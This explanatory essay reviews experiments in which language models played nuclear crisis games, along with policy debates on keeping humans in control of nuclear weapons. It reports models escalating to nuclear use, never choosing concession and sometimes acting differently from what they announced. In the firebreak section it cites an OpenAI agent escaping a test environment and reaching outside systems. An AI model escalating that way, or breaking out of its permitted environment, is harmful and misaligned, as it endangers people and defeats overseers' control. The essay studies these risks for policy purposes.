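Few public experiments test how AI would advise a leader in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games.

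On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

| Outcome | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited military use | 95% of games |
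| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 76% of games |
| A model reached full strategic nuclear war | Three times, once by choice and twice through the accident rule |
| A model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender | Never |

The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never went further than returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

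GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The accidents show the danger of operating close to a limit, as with the nearly full water tank. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. That left it one accident away from full strategic war, and the accident rule then caused that war even though the model had not chosen it.

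### Why other tests give different results

Other researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that the leadership expected to win.

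| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a whole crisis against another model or itself | Tactical weapons in 64% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Choose one final move against a defenceless opponent | All 90 runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponents, the deadlines and the goals the researchers gave the models.

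A model's advice can change with the language used, or even when the same question is repeated. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who asked such a model once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

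Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating experiments with only AI players as war games, because war games are meant to study how people make decisions under pressure and these experiments provide no data on people. They also find the models' escalation unsurprising. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Models learn from these texts and see much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war.

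This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave, but a weaker one to using them as a warning about AI advisers, where the AI's behaviour is what matters. Payne presents the work mainly as a study of how the models reason, and writes that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. None of these experiments measured how an AI's advice would change a human leader's choice.

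In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay built on Payne's approach with more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In hundreds of runs, a side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its national survival was at risk. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare. Keay sees such simulations as a way to explore how a crisis might develop, not as predictions.

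Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. However, the models had been given doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games as background, so they and the human experts may be repeating the same ideas. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The commentary also gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred.

### What governments have promised

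In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a May 2026 report to other governments, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. This goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers the information that reaches the president and the steps that carry out the order, as well as the decision itself.

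Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, so Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. But the Arms Control Association points out that the states that have made such statements have not agreed on definitions or rules for AI tools, and that the major powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), tried to make the commitments more specific. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

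The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani report that no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Against | United States, Britain and France | The text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command and control |
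| Against | Russia | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Against | Israel and North Korea | RSIS reports none |
| Abstained | China | Similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states |
| Abstained | Pakistan | The text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |
| Abstained | India | RSIS reports none |

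Most of these governments had already promised not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so the vote is not evidence that they want to. It suggests instead that they resist outside pressure to explain how they will keep that promise. The resolution is not legally binding, so even a vote in favour would not have required them to explain.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

People made the decisions during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and they still put nuclear forces on alert. A rule that only a person may order a launch prevents an AI from firing missiles by itself, but it does not ensure that the person has accurate information, a full range of responses or enough time.

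Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. Payne's results suggest one way this could happen, since a model that never considers concessions worthwhile might leave them off the list. A leader who chose from that list would still formally be in control. This omission is not inevitable, because the models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often chose not to escalate when the researchers listed that option. Planners could require every list to include waiting, contacting the other side and making a concession.

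A leader also needs a way to reject the whole assessment. Podvig suggests that the officers in 1980 might have ended the alert sooner if their checklist had included an option such as "I don't trust this thing". Automation bias would make that option harder to choose if the warning came from an AI with a good record.

AI could lengthen or shorten the time a leader has to decide. Suppose a missile launched from a submarine will land in 12 minutes. Detection takes one minute, assessment takes four, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes another four, so the leader has three minutes to decide. An AI that completed the assessment in one minute would double that to six. This is the best argument for using AI in these decisions, and it fits the American, British and French complaint that the UN resolution ignored the benefits.

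If AI analyzes a missile warning faster, leaders have more time to decide, but this helps only if the assessment remains reliable. For example, if the AI saves four minutes that officers would have spent calling radar stations, the leader loses an independent check. Militaries could also use faster analysis to speed up their own operations, which would leave both sides with less time.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a more demanding minimum, under which decision-makers should know when an AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Staff could meet these conditions during peacetime planning by spending weeks checking an AI's work, but doing so would be much harder when missiles appeared to be minutes away.

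### Automated barriers and longer decision times

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network recommends several layers of such barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. It cites a recent incident where an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, but notes that this does not show a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

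Firebreaks limit an AI's authority, much as a mechanical stop limits how far a valve can turn. They would help against a system that tried to send an order, but they would not have prevented the alarms of 1979 or 1980, because people carried out every step that followed the false data. Protecting against false warnings would also require limits on how people respond. For example, command centres could refuse to raise the alert level until two kinds of sensor that share no software both showed an attack. But a broken sensor could then delay the response to a real attack.

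States could also give leaders more time by taking missiles off high alert, which is called de-alerting. If warheads were stored separately, for instance, a launch would take hours or days to prepare. Critics reply that both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that the faster side could be tempted to strike first. One country also cannot easily verify that another has kept its missiles off alert.

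The European Leadership Network also recommends tested hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and repeated "fail-safe reviews", in which each state checks whether its safeguards still work as it adds AI. Hotlines and notices help leaders quickly learn what the other side is doing. The reviews could test whether corrupted data would get past both the AI and the officers who rely on it.

Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. They could do this without changing their weapons by deciding to retaliate only after an attack has landed, as the Soviet Union planned to do in 1983. A real attack might then destroy more of their missiles and kill the people who would give the order, so they would need a reliable chain of command and submarines or other forces that would survive. But waiting would greatly reduce the danger from false alarms, whether from a faulty chip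 or an AI, because after about half an hour states would see that no missiles had arrived.
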